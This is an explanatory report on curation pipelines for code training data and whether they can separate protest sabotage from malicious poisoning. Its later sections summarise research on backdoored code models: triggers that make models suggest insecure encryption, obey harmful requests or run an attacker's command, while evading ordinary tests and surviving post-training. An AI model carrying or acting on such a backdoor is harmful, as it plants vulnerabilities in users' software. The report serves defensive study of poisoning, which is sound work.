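# Can pretraining pipelines tell protest sabotage from malicious poisoning in code corpora?

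## Code corpora, poisoning and intent

Language models learn to write computer programs mostly from code that people have published on the internet. A *code corpus* is a large collection of source code gathered to train a model. Developers use it mainly for *pretraining*, the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next token (a word, a symbol or a piece of one) in text and code. *Fine-tuning* is further training of a pretrained model on a smaller dataset. Before training, developers run the data through a *curation pipeline*, a sequence of steps that selects, filters and deduplicates it.

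Training code comes from the public, so anyone can try to influence what a model learns. Some people put faulty or junk code where AI companies will collect it, to protest or deter unlicensed training. Others could plant code that trains a model to suggest insecure programs. Both kinds of file would reach the same pipeline, along with a lot of ordinary code that contains mistakes.

### Public code as training data

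Developers train models on public code because a model needs examples of programs to learn programming, and public sites hold far more of them than any one company could write. Code may also help with tasks unrelated to programming, though the evidence is mixed. *At Which Training Stage Does Code Data Help LLMs Reasoning?* (2023) compared a model of 2.6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) trained on text and code with models trained on text alone. The mixed model did better on most reasoning tasks, and it outdid even a text-only model five times its size. *How Does Code Pretraining Affect Language Model Task Performance?* (2024) varied the share of code and found gains on some tasks but losses on purely linguistic and factual ones. In *The Magic Correlations* (2026), small models trained on more code tended to score better on some tests of social reasoning and worse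 on tests of physical common sense.

Developers collect code mainly from public repositories and web crawls. A public repository is a project's folder of files, usually on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share their work. A web crawl is a mass download of web pages, some of which contain code. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a pretraining corpus of about 10.6 trillion tokens. Its code came from openly licensed files in public repositories and from pages containing code in Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. The developers also added synthetic code. All seven open code datasets listed in *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025) draw on GitHub, either directly or through an archive or an earlier dataset.

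These collections are too large for people to read in full. Hugging Face's *The Stack v3*, released in 2026, is the largest open code corpus. Its full version has 113.7 terabytes of code from 224 million repositories, and its file listing has 43.9 billion entries. For 28.3 billion of those, the corpus records only that the file exists. Opening the remaining 15.6 billion at one per second, day and night, would take a person almost 500 years. The smaller version meant for training still has about 4.9 trillion tokens.

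No editor decides which projects belong, either. Hugging Face made its list by merging the GitHub repositories in two public records, one of activity on the site and one of archived source code. A program then downloaded them, leaving out little-noticed copies of other projects. The first entries displayed in the training version include a navigation-bar exercise and a music survey, both with no stars (bookmarks from other users). Hugging Face warns that the dataset may contain malicious code. Such code can also spread widely, since Nvidia and JetBrains are among the companies that trained models on earlier versions, according to *Fresh Data for Coding Models*.

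The crawl for The Stack v3 ended in August 2025, and the supply of code has grown sharply since. Tom's Hardware's *GitHub says massive influx of AI-generated code* reports that monthly commits (saved changes) rose sixfold in one year, to 7.4 billion. In September 2026, more than 40% of pull requests (proposals to change a project) began as an AI agent's draft, according to EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026).

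Pipelines therefore sort files automatically. *Near-deduplication* removes files that are almost identical to others in the corpus. A *quality classifier* is a model that scores documents so developers can drop the low-scoring ones. Code pipelines also apply simple rules about a file's form, such as limits on line length.

### Content, effect and intent

*Data poisoning* means deliberately placing data in a training set to change what the model learns. This definition involves three things that discussions of poisoned code often conflate. The content is the text of the file, the effect is any difference the file makes to a model trained on it, and the intent is the reason someone put it there.

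A curation pipeline can directly inspect only a file's content. Measuring the file's effect requires training a model. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a guide to attacks and defences from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, describes an early defence that measured the effect of each training example and removed any whose addition lowered the model's accuracy. This worked for a small spam filter, but it isn't feasible for a large language model and billions of source files. A file's effect also depends on the rest of the corpus, so a mistake that does nothing in one file may matter if thousands of files repeat it.

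Evidence of intent mostly lies outside the file. A repository's age, owner and popularity may offer hints, and sometimes the people responsible announce what they are doing. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a study of online conflict over AI, recommends that developers use such announcements as a warning signal, because they do not depend on what the file looks like. The study also shows that the content and declared purpose of code can be known when its effect is not. It examined faulty code from Poison Fountain, a protest service that feeds such code to web crawlers, but did not train a model on it.

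Content can also be insufficient, in principle, to settle the matter. Vassilev and colleagues report a finding that backdoors, which are hidden behaviours planted in a model, cannot be told apart from natural features of the data unless the defender assumes something about the attack. The work behind that finding built a detector on the assumption that the backdoor was the strongest feature in the data. Such a detector works only if its assumption holds, which is one reason to doubt that a defence built for one kind of poisoning will work on another.

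### Protest, malice and their usual methods

Poisoning can be classified by the effect its maker wants or by the maker's reason. *Untargeted poisoning* is meant to lower a model's general performance. *Targeted poisoning* is meant to produce one chosen behaviour and leave the rest of the model's behaviour unchanged. Often that behaviour is a *backdoor*, which appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. For example, researchers have made code completion models that suggest insecure code in chosen circumstances.

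*Protest sabotage* is data poisoning meant to object to or deter AI training, usually by making models worse overall. *Malicious poisoning* is data poisoning meant to harm a model's users, usually by implanting a specific behaviour.

Protest tends to go with untargeted poisoning and malice with targeted poisoning. A protester who objects to the whole product has reason to want all of it to get worse. An attacker who wants insecure code inside other people's software needs those people to keep using the model, so it had better work well the rest of the time. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) similarly describes an attacker who wants the model to show the chosen behaviour reliably when the trigger is present and to keep its normal abilities otherwise.

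The two methods also leave different evidence after training. Vassilev and colleagues point out that untargeted poisoning is usually detectable because it lowers standard performance measures. Ordinary evaluations can miss a backdoor because they are unlikely to include the trigger. Some simple untargeted attacks may also need a large percentage of the training set, whereas Zhang and colleagues cite a result in which 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor in models of up to 13 billion parameters. A search for large volumes of bad data would probably miss 250 documents.

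Still, these pairings are only tendencies. Nightshade, a tool that artists use against image generators, is a form of protest with a targeted effect. Zhang and colleagues note that fewer than 100 poisoned images can corrupt a model's response to a prompt. A programmer with a similar grievance could plant a backdoor in code. Attackers can also spread junk. According to Vassilev and colleagues, the first poisoning attacks that security researchers described degraded whole systems for detecting computer worms and spam, and a company's rival or enemy might want to degrade its code model in the same way.

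The categories in published classifications do not correspond to motives. Vassilev and colleagues use "availability" for poisoning that makes a model worse overall, and "integrity" for attacks on chosen inputs. Zhang and colleagues class protest services that supply faulty code as integrity attacks, and reserve "availability" for tools that waste a crawler's time and bandwidth. A reader who took "integrity attack" to mean "malicious backdoor" would misread their results.

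### One function in four versions

Suppose a library lends books for a fixed number of days, and a book is late once it has been out for longer than that. This short Python function counts the late books correctly:

```python
def late_books(days_out, limit):
    return sum(1 for d in days_out if d > limit)
```

A tired programmer might write "greater than or equal to" where the rule calls for "greater than". The function still runs, but it now counts books due back today as late:

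```python
def late_books(days_out, limit):
    return sum(1 for d in days_out if d >= limit)
```

Suppose a protester who wants to publish a faulty version of the function types exactly the same two lines. The deliberate bug would then differ from the accidental one only in intent, and no examination of the text could separate them. In otherwise identical corpora, they would also have the same effect on a model. A pipeline might still use the file's origin, or the same odd mistake across many files by one author, as evidence, but that evidence would be about the source or the pattern rather than these two lines.

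The last version gives the right answer and contains *dead code*, which is code that never runs or whose result is never used:

```python
def late_books(days_out, limit):
    doubled = limit * 2
    return sum(1 for d in days_out if d > limit)
```

The middle line calculates a number that the function never uses. Programmers leave lines like this behind when they change their minds, but someone could also add one on purpose to alter what a model learns. A test that runs the function would pass. A tool that looks for unused results would flag the file, but the flag would not show whether the line was left over or added on purpose.

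### Measuring a detector's mistakes

A poison detector sorts files into those it flags and those it leaves alone. Three numbers describe how well it does this. *Recall* is the share of poisoned files that it flags. The *false positive rate* is the share of clean files that it wrongly flags. The *false discovery rate* is the share of flagged files that are in fact clean. The last two sound alike but answer different questions, as an invented test on 10,000 files shows:

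| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Poisoned files | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Clean files | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 585 | 9,415 | 10,000 |

Recall is 90 out of 100, or 90%, and the false positive rate is 495 out of 9,900, or 5%. Of the 585 files the detector flagged, 495 were clean, which gives a false discovery rate of about 85%. This rate is high despite the low false positive rate because clean files far outnumber poisoned ones. With only 10 poisoned files in the 10,000 and the same recall and false positive rate, about 98% of the flags would be wrong.

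Real detectors have this problem too. Zhang and colleagues tested language models on a different task, spotting toxic Reddit posts. One model caught 98% of the toxic posts, but half of its flags were wrong, in a sample where about one post in seven was toxic. If poisoned files make up a much smaller share of a code corpus, a detector with the same detection and false positive rates would have a far larger share of wrong flags. The false positive rate also determines how much good material is lost. A rate of 1%, spread evenly over the training version of The Stack v3, would remove around 49 billion tokens.

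These measures depend on what counts as clean. In a test of poison detection, the accidentally faulty library function is clean because nobody planted it, so flagging it is a false positive. A developer who only wants better code may still want it removed. Removing the correct function with its leftover line, however, deprives the corpus of a working example.

When both threats are present, a defence can therefore miss one because it was designed for the other. For example, a filter for bulk junk can let through a few well-formed files that carry a backdoor. A defence can also overreact by treating protest sabotage as a backdoor attack or by deleting ordinary code that resembles either. A rule against unused results, adopted to catch planted dead code, would delete the working library function above and keep the one with the wrong comparison.

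## What the StarCoder2 pipeline checks before training

StarCoder2 is a family of three open code models released in 2024 by BigCode, a research collaboration led by Hugging Face and the software company ServiceNow. Its dataset, The Stack v2, has the best-documented public curation pipeline. *StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2* (Lozhkov, Li and colleagues, 2024) gives the rules for each step and often the number of files it removed. Hugging Face later used largely the same method for The Stack v3, so the details are still relevant.

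### Source, licence and opt-outs

BigCode took its source code from a September 2023 copy of Software Heritage, a non-profit archive of public code. It extracted GitHub repositories, kept only the latest version of each one's main branch, and dropped repositories with identical contents. Apart from a limit of 10 megabytes per compressed file, this stage selected files by where they were stored and how recent they were.

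BigCode next checked the code's licences. GitHub's public activity records gave no licence for about 97% of repositories. For these, BigCode ran a detection program on files with names like LICENSE or README, then applied any licence it found to the other files in the same part of the repository. It kept code with no licence and code with permissive licences, which allow reuse under few conditions. It excluded code with commercial licences and code with copyleft licences, which require people to share modified versions on the same terms. A file's licence status therefore often came from a neighbouring file and did not depend on how the code worked.

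Owners could also ask BigCode to leave out their code, regardless of what it did. A public tool called "Am I in The Stack" let programmers check whether the dataset included their repositories, and BigCode announced the StarCoder2 training run so that they could opt out by 20 November 2023. BigCode then removed 1,561 repositories (22,066 files) associated with 91 users and organisations. Hugging Face offers the same option for The Stack v3 and removes opted-out repositories before each update. This gives programmers who object to AI training an alternative to sabotage, but only if they hear about it, and only for this family of datasets.

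### Near-deduplication

Programmers often copy each other's files. BigCode removed 78% of the files as near-duplicates from one of its smaller sources, a set of notebooks (documents that mix code with explanation) from the data science site Kaggle. For the main corpus, BigCode removed near-duplicates before applying the other filters, according to a Hugging Face forum reply.

To compare two files, the pipeline breaks each one into 5-grams, or runs of five consecutive tokens, and treats the file as the set of 5-grams it contains. The *Jaccard similarity* of two sets, A and B, is the number of members they share divided by the number of different members they have between them:

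J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

The result is 0 for files that share no 5-grams and 1 for files with the same set of 5-grams. BigCode used a threshold of 0.7 for near-duplicates.

Suppose two projects each include a copy of the same date-handling library, and one team has changed a few lines. Each copy has 1,000 different 5-grams, and 960 of them are the same. Together the copies have 1,000 + 1,000 − 960 = 1,040 different 5-grams, so their similarity is 960/1,040, or about 0.92. The pipeline would treat them as duplicates and keep one. Suppose also that a calculator and a web form open with the same licence notice. The calculator has 650 different 5-grams, the web form has 850, and they share only the 150 in the notice. Their similarity is 150/1,350, or about 0.11, so the pipeline would keep both.

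Comparing the full sets for every pair of files would take far too long, since 500 million files form about 125 quadrillion pairs. *MinHash* speeds up the comparison by replacing each set with a short signature. A hash function turns each 5-gram into a number that looks random but is always the same for that 5-gram, and the program keeps only the smallest number from each file. The smallest number across both files is equally likely to come from any of their distinct 5-grams. If it comes from one they share, the two files have the same minimum, and otherwise their minimums differ. The probability of a match is therefore the number of shared 5-grams divided by the number of distinct 5-grams across both files, which is the Jaccard similarity.

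A single match or mismatch is weak evidence, so the program repeats this with many hash functions and uses the share of matches as its estimate. With the 256 hash functions that The Stack v3 uses, the two date libraries would match on about 236 on average, and the calculator and web form on about 28. Locality-sensitive hashing then sorts the signatures into buckets so that similar files tend to land together, and the program only has to check files that share a bucket.

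BigCode kept one file from each group of near-duplicates. It preferred repositories with more stars and forks (copies that other users make to work on), and broke ties by the date of the latest change. For The Stack v3, Hugging Face also goes by stars and forks, then prefers a permissive licence and finally the oldest repository. *UltraData-Code* (Tu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) deduplicated less strictly, keeping about half of each group. Deduplication uses text overlap and the popularity of the sources, but doesn't test which copy works better.

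*Fresh Data for Coding Models* reports that a deduplication bug in The Stack v2 discarded more files than BigCode intended. The Stack v3 checks the estimated similarity of each candidate pair to avoid false matches.

### Rules about a file's form

BigCode then applied simple rules to remove data files, machine-generated code and other material it considered poor for training. These were the main ones for ordinary source code:

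| Property | BigCode removed a file if |
|---|---|
| Length | it had more than 100,000 lines |
| Line length | its lines averaged more than 100 characters, or any line exceeded 1,000 |
| Letters | fewer than 25% of its characters were alphabetic |
| Encoded data | a single encoded string exceeded 1,024 characters, or such strings made up over half the file |
| Automatic generation | a detection tool, or a phrase in the first five lines, marked it as generated |

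Some formats had their own rules. A web page, for example, needed at least 100 characters of visible text, and that text had to make up at least a fifth of the file. Fifteen volunteers also inspected about 1,000 file extensions and excluded 130.

These rules removed little ordinary code in some languages. Near-deduplication left 56.93 million Python files, and all the remaining steps together removed about 1.3% of them, leaving 56.19 million in the full training set. Web pages fell from 90 million to 5 million, partly because BigCode capped their total size.

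All three versions of the late-books function would pass the rules, including the one with the wrong comparison, because they have short lines, plenty of letters and no encoded data. Zhang and colleagues rebuilt the StarCoder2 filters and found that faulty code from Poison Fountain passed almost as often as ordinary GitHub code. They concluded that the filters check the form of code but not its logic or its use of APIs (the functions that other software provides).

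*An Empirical Study on Influence-Based Pretraining Data Selection* (2026) calls rules of this kind the predominant approach and notes that they often fail to detect whether a file makes sense as a whole. The pipeline in *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) refines them by setting separate limits for each programming language, based on what files in that language usually look like. It also removes code that programmers have copied into their projects from other projects.

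### Personal data and malware

BigCode used the StarPII model to find names, email addresses, passwords, access keys and similar details in source code. This step edits files rather than deleting them. In The Stack v3, for instance, Hugging Face replaces each detected item with a placeholder.

BigCode scanned the data for malware with ClamAV, an antivirus program that compares files with signatures, or patterns taken from known threats. It left out signatures that their publisher considered likely to cause false positives. The scan removed 59,442 of 654 million files, or 0.009%. This was the only step aimed at malicious code, and it looked for known malware. A shopping site with a security hole is not malware, so it would not normally have a virus signature, but a model could still learn insecure coding from it. Hugging Face lists no malware scan among the cleaning steps for The Stack v3.

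BigCode also removed files containing material from several of the tests it would use to evaluate StarCoder2. This kept the models from scoring well just because they had seen the answers.

### Quality classifiers

It is hard to write fixed rules that identify documents worth learning from, so many developers add a quality classifier. They usually start by using a large language model to score a sample of documents according to written instructions. They then train a much smaller model to predict those scores, run it over the whole corpus and choose a cut-off. This takes less compute than scoring every document with the large model.

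FineWeb-Edu, a collection of web pages selected for educational value, was built using a classifier of this type, which scores each page from 0 to 5. DCLM, another large collection of web text, also uses a learned quality classifier. Developers can combine such filters. The small language model described in *IMU-1* (2026) was trained on DCLM pages that scored above 2.75 on the FineWeb-Edu classifier, and the developers raised the cut-off to 3.2 for a later stage. The score predicts how educational the large model would find a page, without checking the page's claims.

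The same approach spread to code. For *Textbooks Are All You Need* (2023), researchers asked GPT-4 to rate about 100,000 Python samples by how useful they would be to a beginner, then trained a classifier on those ratings to score more than 35 million samples. *SmolLM2* (2025) introduced Stack-Edu, which keeps only the educational and well-documented files from StarCoder2's training data, reducing it from about 450 billion tokens to 125 billion. Stack-Edu's classifiers learned from 500,000 pieces of code scored by Llama 3, according to *Rewriting Pre-Training Data Boosts LLM Performance in Math and Code* (Fujii, Tajima and colleagues, 2025). StarCoder2 itself used a learned quality filter for Stack Overflow questions and answers, but not for source code.

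*Seed-Coder* (2025), from the Chinese company ByteDance, gives the most detail about what earns a high score from such a classifier. A DeepSeek model scored 222,066 files from 0 to 10 for readability, modularity, clarity and reusability. Its instructions described high-quality code as having sensible names, a reasonable number of comments and well-separated parts. They also asked for code without logical errors, but the model judged this by reading the file. ByteDance trained a smaller model on the scores and used it to drop roughly the lowest-scoring 10% of files.

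Well-presented code can still be wrong. One of ByteDance's examples is a tidy, clearly explained function that prints a description of the temperature. Its first condition requires a temperature both below 0 and above 1, which is impossible. The function also prints "Very Cold" for temperatures that its explanation calls "Cold". ByteDance used the example to argue that people and hand-written rules overlook such errors. Formatting also skewed the scores from ByteDance's own model, at least on web pages. Shopping and documentation sites scored higher because of their standard formatting, while forums scored lower despite valuable content, and ByteDance had to correct for this.

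The evidence that quality scores improve models is mixed. Tu and colleagues trained a small model on Python files selected in different ways and tested it on programming problems. The model got 24.0% right when trained on files chosen only by a quality score, using Seed-Coder's instructions, and 25.2% when trained on the broader pool those files came from. Selecting files for algorithmic content gave 37.1%, and combining that with the quality score and the removal of unsuitable file types gave 43.1%. The quality threshold probably did little by itself because 92% of the Python data already met it. In the same tests, training on Stack-Edu gave 27.1%, compared with 17.8% for The Stack v2, but the two datasets also contain different mixes of programming languages.

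A high cut-off may not be the best way to use the scores either. *Olmo 3* (2025), which describes an open language model, reports that sampling from the top-scoring fifth of Stack-Edu's files in each language worked better than taking the highest-scoring files first.

### Compiling, rewriting and running code

Some pipelines use programming tools to check code. Fujii and colleagues built a dataset called SwallowCode from Python files in The Stack v2 that had already been through BigCode's curation. They first tried to compile each file, which translates it into a form the computer can run but does not run it, and removed the 9.7% that failed. BigCode had accepted these files even though they were not valid in Python 3.10, but some may have been written for older versions.

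They then ran a linter, which checks for style problems and suspicious patterns, and discarded another 34.3%. Together the two filters raised the trained model's score on HumanEval, a test of short programming problems, by one or two points. Having a language model score the files added less than one more point, so the researchers dropped that step.

Rewriting the files helped much more. A Llama 3.3 model first improved names, comments and structure, which added seven to nine points. It then made the programs self-contained, replaced slow algorithms and expanded trivial snippets into fuller examples, which added another five or six points. The two passes needed only 22% more computing than scoring the files would have.

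The new model trains on another model's rewrite of each file, which might correct a mistake, preserve it or add one. Fujii and colleagues chose their steps by how well the trained models performed, which does not show how often each of these happened, and they warn that insecure coding patterns may remain. Rewriting also lowered scores on another test by about ten points because the new function names did not match the ones the test expected.

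Other developers have adopted the method. The Olmo 3 team recreated SwallowCode under a more permissive licence, but its version raised HumanEval scores by 5.0 points, while the original raised them by 10.3. *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026) combines rules, model scores, near-deduplication and rewriting in one pipeline. The model in *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) trained on real code alongside reviews, explanations, translations and rewritten versions of it, so a flaw in the original file could still reach the model directly.

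Fewer pipelines run the code. The pipeline for Mify-Coder, the small model described in *State-of-the-art Small Language Coder Model* (2025), included "selective execution checks" to remove code that would not run. These can catch a crash that a syntax check would miss, but they would not catch the faulty late-books function, which runs and returns the wrong number. Catching that error requires a test with the right answer. Tu and colleagues had a model write exercises with solutions and tests, but they describe accepting each exercise based on whether all its parts were present, not whether the solution passed the tests.

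One obstacle is that repository files often need other files or software to work. Lozhkov and colleagues mention this problem when discussing compilation. When they needed programs that would compile, they used self-contained solutions to programming problems instead of repository files.

### What leading laboratories disclose

Few developers publish as much as BigCode. Lozhkov and colleagues noted in 2024 that OpenAI and Google offered paid access to GPT-4 and Gemini without disclosing how they had developed them. Mistral, DeepSeek and others released their models' weights (the numbers a model learns in training) but not the training data. A year later, *Seed-Coder* made a similar point about Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3, and added that many reports on open models gave only an overview of data processing.

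*Model See, Model Do?* (2026) found that only two of the 50 best models on a popular coding benchmark had open training data, and both were versions of StarCoder2. Zhang and colleagues add that AI companies' crawlers do not publish what they fetch or store. Outsiders therefore usually can't tell whether a leading laboratory runs the code in its training data, rewrites it or searches it for poison. A private pipeline might catch much more than StarCoder2's, or it might have the same weaknesses.

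### Form, origin and correctness

The table sorts the checks by what they examine, and shows which ones BigCode applied to StarCoder2's main source code:

| Check | What it examines | Type | Used on StarCoder2's source code? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Archive and branch | Where and when the file was stored | Origin | Yes |
| Licence | Declared terms of use | Origin | Yes |
| Opt-out | The owner's request | Origin | Yes |
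| Near-deduplication | Overlap with other files, then popularity | Form and origin | Yes |
| Rules | Length, characters and markers | Form | Yes |
| Personal data | Text that looks like private details | Form | Yes |
| Malware scan | Resemblance to known malware | Form | Yes |
| Quality classifier | Likely score from a language model | Mostly form | No |
| Compiler or linter | Syntax, style and suspicious patterns | Mostly form | No |
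| Execution check | Whether the program runs | Partly correctness | No |
| Unit tests | Whether results match expected answers | Correctness | No |

BigCode included some tested code from other sources, such as a collection of more than 200,000 functions that its makers had translated into less common programming languages and checked with unit tests. It was one of several small mathematics and coding datasets that together supplied 5.8 billion of the largest model's 913 billion unique tokens, or about 0.6%. StarCoder2 also trained on pull requests, which BigCode filtered by human judgement, keeping only those that someone had approved or merged.

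## Poisoned code completion models

Code that passes a malware scan can still train a model to write insecure code, and an attacker could plant such code. Researchers have demonstrated this kind of malicious poisoning since at least 2020, starting with small code completion models, which suggest how to continue the code a programmer is typing.

### Insecure suggestions on cue

In *You Autocomplete Me*, Schuster, Song and colleagues (2020) considered an attacker who could add files to public repositories used for training but had no other access to the model. The attacker also couldn't see or change what programmers typed, so the trigger had to be something programmers write anyway, such as the line where they choose how to encrypt data, rather than a secret password.

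The researchers picked three suggestions that look plausible but weaken a program's security. The first was ECB, an encryption mode that encodes each block of data separately, so identical blocks give identical output and reveal patterns in the original. The second was SSLv3, an obsolete protocol for secure connections that can let an eavesdropper steal passwords. The third was using too few rounds of the calculation that turns a password into an encryption key, which makes the password easier to guess. Programmers were already making mistakes like these. A reviewer of the paper noticed that two of the three real projects in the case studies misused encryption in other ways.

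Schuster and colleagues trained two kinds of model on 2,800 popular Python repositories. One was based on GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, and the other on Pythia, a system that Microsoft had used in its Visual Studio editor. They then trained new versions with at least 800 poisoned files in the corpus for each insecure suggestion. To test the models, they inserted security choices into real files that the models had not seen and counted how often the models ranked the insecure option first.

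They also tried to single out particular programmers. Files from one company, project or developer often share text that is rare elsewhere, such as a copyright notice or the name of an internal module. A poisoned model can learn to make the insecure suggestion when that text is present and a secure one otherwise. They call this a "targeted" attack and an attack on everyone "untargeted". Both are targeted poisoning in the usual sense, because each is meant to produce one chosen behaviour.

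The table shows how often the GPT-2 model put the insecure option first:

| Insecure suggestion | Clean model | Attack on everyone | Attack on one project: its files | Attack on one project: other files |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| ECB encryption | 0.0% | 100.0% | 49.5% | 22.0% |
| SSLv3 protocol | 2.2% | 90.5% | 46.3% | 25.0% |
| Too few rounds | 0.6% | 77.4% | 37.7% | 25.4% |

The attack on everyone was very effective, but targeting a chosen project worked less well. The insecure suggestion appeared in at most about half of the chosen project's files, and it also appeared in roughly a quarter of other projects' files. Results for Pythia varied more. ECB never became its top suggestion, but an attack on chosen projects made SSLv3 the top suggestion in 96.7% of their files and 11.7% of others.

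The paper's most striking figures, including a model that suggested ECB with 100% confidence in one chosen project, come from *model poisoning*. In this attack, the attacker alters a trained model directly, for example by controlling the editor plugin that contains it. The figures do not apply to someone who can only publish code.

Ordinary testing would not have exposed the models trained on poisoned data. The poisoned GPT-2 models included the correct completion in their first five suggestions 92.6% to 92.9% of the time, compared with 92.7% for the clean version. Testing how well the models predicted other features of the same software libraries did reveal damage, but someone would have to suspect those libraries to run that test. Average accuracy fell from 60% to 50% for encryption and from 41% to 29% for secure connections.

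These models were small, and the experiment began with the poisoned files already in the corpus. Some checks in a modern pipeline might have removed those files, but a compile check would not have, because the researchers made sure the files were valid Python.

### Removing visibly insecure code

One possible defence is to delete training files that contain insecure code. Developers can look for these files with static analysis tools, which examine code without running it. This works against careless attackers. *TrojanPuzzle* (Aghakhani, Dai et al., 2023) found that an existing rule for one such tool caught every poisoned file in an openly insecure example. It also showed that poisoned files could avoid this kind of detection and still teach a model to suggest insecure code.

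Their main tests used a 350-million-parameter version of CodeGen, an open code model. For each of four types of vulnerability, they fine-tuned the model on 80,000 Python files, 160 (0.2%) of them poisoned. One type lets an attacker tamper with a database, and another exposes files outside a permitted folder. For each vulnerability, they gave the model 40 unfinished programs it had not seen and asked for ten suggestions per program.

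When the poison contained openly insecure code, at least one of the ten suggestions contained the intended vulnerability for about 42% of the programs. The rate fell to about 20% with TrojanPuzzle, the method that best hides the insecure code, but this was still well above the original model's average of about 4%. That average was above zero because the original model already made two of the four mistakes occasionally.

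More training did not make the attacks stronger. In the test involving file access, TrojanPuzzle's success rate fell from 52.5% after two passes through the data to 17.5% after ten. The attacks worked best on two vulnerabilities whose insecure code was already fairly common in public repositories, and worst on one whose insecure code appeared only seven times in 18,310 repositories. Aghakhani and colleagues suggest that the model had more to unlearn in that case.

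A filter for insecure code is still worth using because it removes openly insecure poison and many accidental vulnerabilities. But it isn't enough, because a model can still learn to write insecure code from files that contain no visibly insecure code.

### The 250-document result

The same 0.2% of The Stack v3's training version would be almost 10 billion tokens, far more than most attackers could plant. If poisoning always required a fixed share of the data, larger corpora would be harder to poison.

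*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, by researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and elsewhere, tested that assumption in 2025. They trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. Each model's training data contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, scattered at random. Larger models mostly got more clean data, as in normal training, so the largest were trained on more than 20 times as much as the smallest.

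The backdoor was meant to make the model write gibberish after a trigger phrase and behave normally otherwise. The researchers compared the perplexity of the model's output, a measure of how unpredictable text is, with and without the trigger, and they considered a rise of more than 50 a success. With 250 documents, the rise exceeded 200 at every model size, but the attack failed with 100. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035% of the usual training data for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest.

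The number of poisoned examples also mattered much more than their share in two other experiments. In one, the researchers continued pretraining an open model (also called Pythia, but unrelated to Microsoft's) so that a trigger made it switch from English to German. In the other, they fine-tuned Llama 3.1 and GPT-3.5 Turbo to obey harmful requests when a trigger was present. For Llama, increasing the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000 made little difference.

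None of these backdoors produced insecure code, and the researchers left open whether more complicated behaviours need more documents. They did not test whether a backdoor planted during pretraining survives realistic post-training, the stages that turn a pretrained model into an assistant. They also put the poisoned documents straight into the training data, so the result does not show how many would get through a curation pipeline.

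Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) showed in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* that attackers could get text into pretraining data through public discussion pages. They also developed a way to estimate whether such text survives crawling and curation. Their analysis covers web crawls, which supply some training code, but not repositories.

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested how post-training affects a backdoor. They pretrained models of up to 4 billion parameters on poisoned web text, then trained them on clean data to act as agents that issue commands to a computer. The backdoor was meant to make an agent download and run an attacker's program. They ran the agent 32 times on each test request and counted the attack as successful if the agent issued the malicious command at least once.

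When poison made up 0.1% of the pretraining data, the attack's success rate on the largest model was 92.7% with a trigger that could occur naturally in a user's request and 10.5% with a rare string. The models almost never issued the command without a trigger, and they scored as well as clean models on general tests. Post-training on clean data therefore does not reliably remove a backdoor.

The amount of poison still mattered. In a single run with the rare trigger, 2,500 poisoned documents gave a success rate of only 1.4%. The gibberish experiment had a much stronger effect with a tenth as many documents, but the two experiments differed in too many ways for a direct comparison. Hu and colleagues planted a fixed command, and they do not know whether pretraining poison could make a coding agent write vulnerabilities to suit each project, which would be closer to the attack that Schuster and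 colleagues had in mind.

### Number and share

Other attacks depend on the share of poisoned data. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model to favour a chosen subject, such as Catholicism, without any trigger. The attack worked as well with 2,000 poisoned examples out of 5,000 as with 4,000 out of 10,000, a 40% share in both cases. In the 250-document study, the number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share even in fine-tuning, so the training stage cannot explain why the two results differ.

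A more likely explanation is that clean data counteracts a broad change but hardly touches a backdoor with a rare trigger. Consider a simplified model that learns only how often each response follows a given situation. The probability *p* that it gives the poisoned response is:

p = n / (n + m)

Here, *n* is the number of poisoned examples of that situation and *m* is the number of clean ones. If the trigger is a phrase that no ordinary document contains, *m* is zero and *p* is 1. Adding a billion clean documents does not change *p*, because none of them shows the model a different way to respond to the phrase.

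A broad change, such as making every answer more favourable to something or all code a little worse, has no such protection, because every clean example shows the model the normal response. In this case, *n* + *m* is the whole dataset and *p* is the poisoned share. With 2,000 poisoned examples and 3,000 clean ones, *p* is 40%. Doubling the clean examples to 6,000 reduces it to 25%.

Treating models as if they just count is a simplification, but it accounts for the main difference between the experiments. Real models seem to learn a pattern only after some minimum exposure, which may be why 100 documents were too few. Clean training that never shows the trigger can also weaken a backdoor, as it slowly did for the model that switched to German.

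Insecure code suggestions probably fall in between, because the trigger is a situation that also occurs in clean code. About 2% of the repositories that Schuster and colleagues used for training, or roughly 56, contained code that chose a mode for AES, a common encryption method. There were at least 800 poisoned files, so the poisoned examples may well have outnumbered the clean ones. If even 0.1% of the 224 million repositories in The Stack v3 contained such code, 224,000 repositories would provide clean examples. An attack on everyone's encryption settings might then need far more than 250 files, but none of these experiments tested that.

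The same reasoning applies to protest sabotage. The 250-document result that campaigners cite concerns a model that wrote normally unless the trigger appeared in its input. It does not show that 250 faulty files would make a model worse at programming in general. The working code in the rest of the corpus would counteract the faulty files.

### Real incidents

There is no publicly confirmed case of someone maliciously poisoning a deployed code model through its training data. This is only weak evidence that it hasn't happened, because people would rarely notice a successful backdoor, and leading laboratories do not publish the data that outsiders would need to trace one.

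In the nearest case, in November 2024, a user asked ChatGPT for a program to buy cryptocurrency on a particular trading platform. The program sent the private key for the user's wallet, which gives complete control of the money, to a fraudulent service. Within 30 minutes of running it, the user had lost about $2,500. Yu Xian, founder of the blockchain security company SlowMist, responded by warning of "AI code poisoning", according to CryptoSlate's *Blockchain security firm warns of AI code poisoning risk*.

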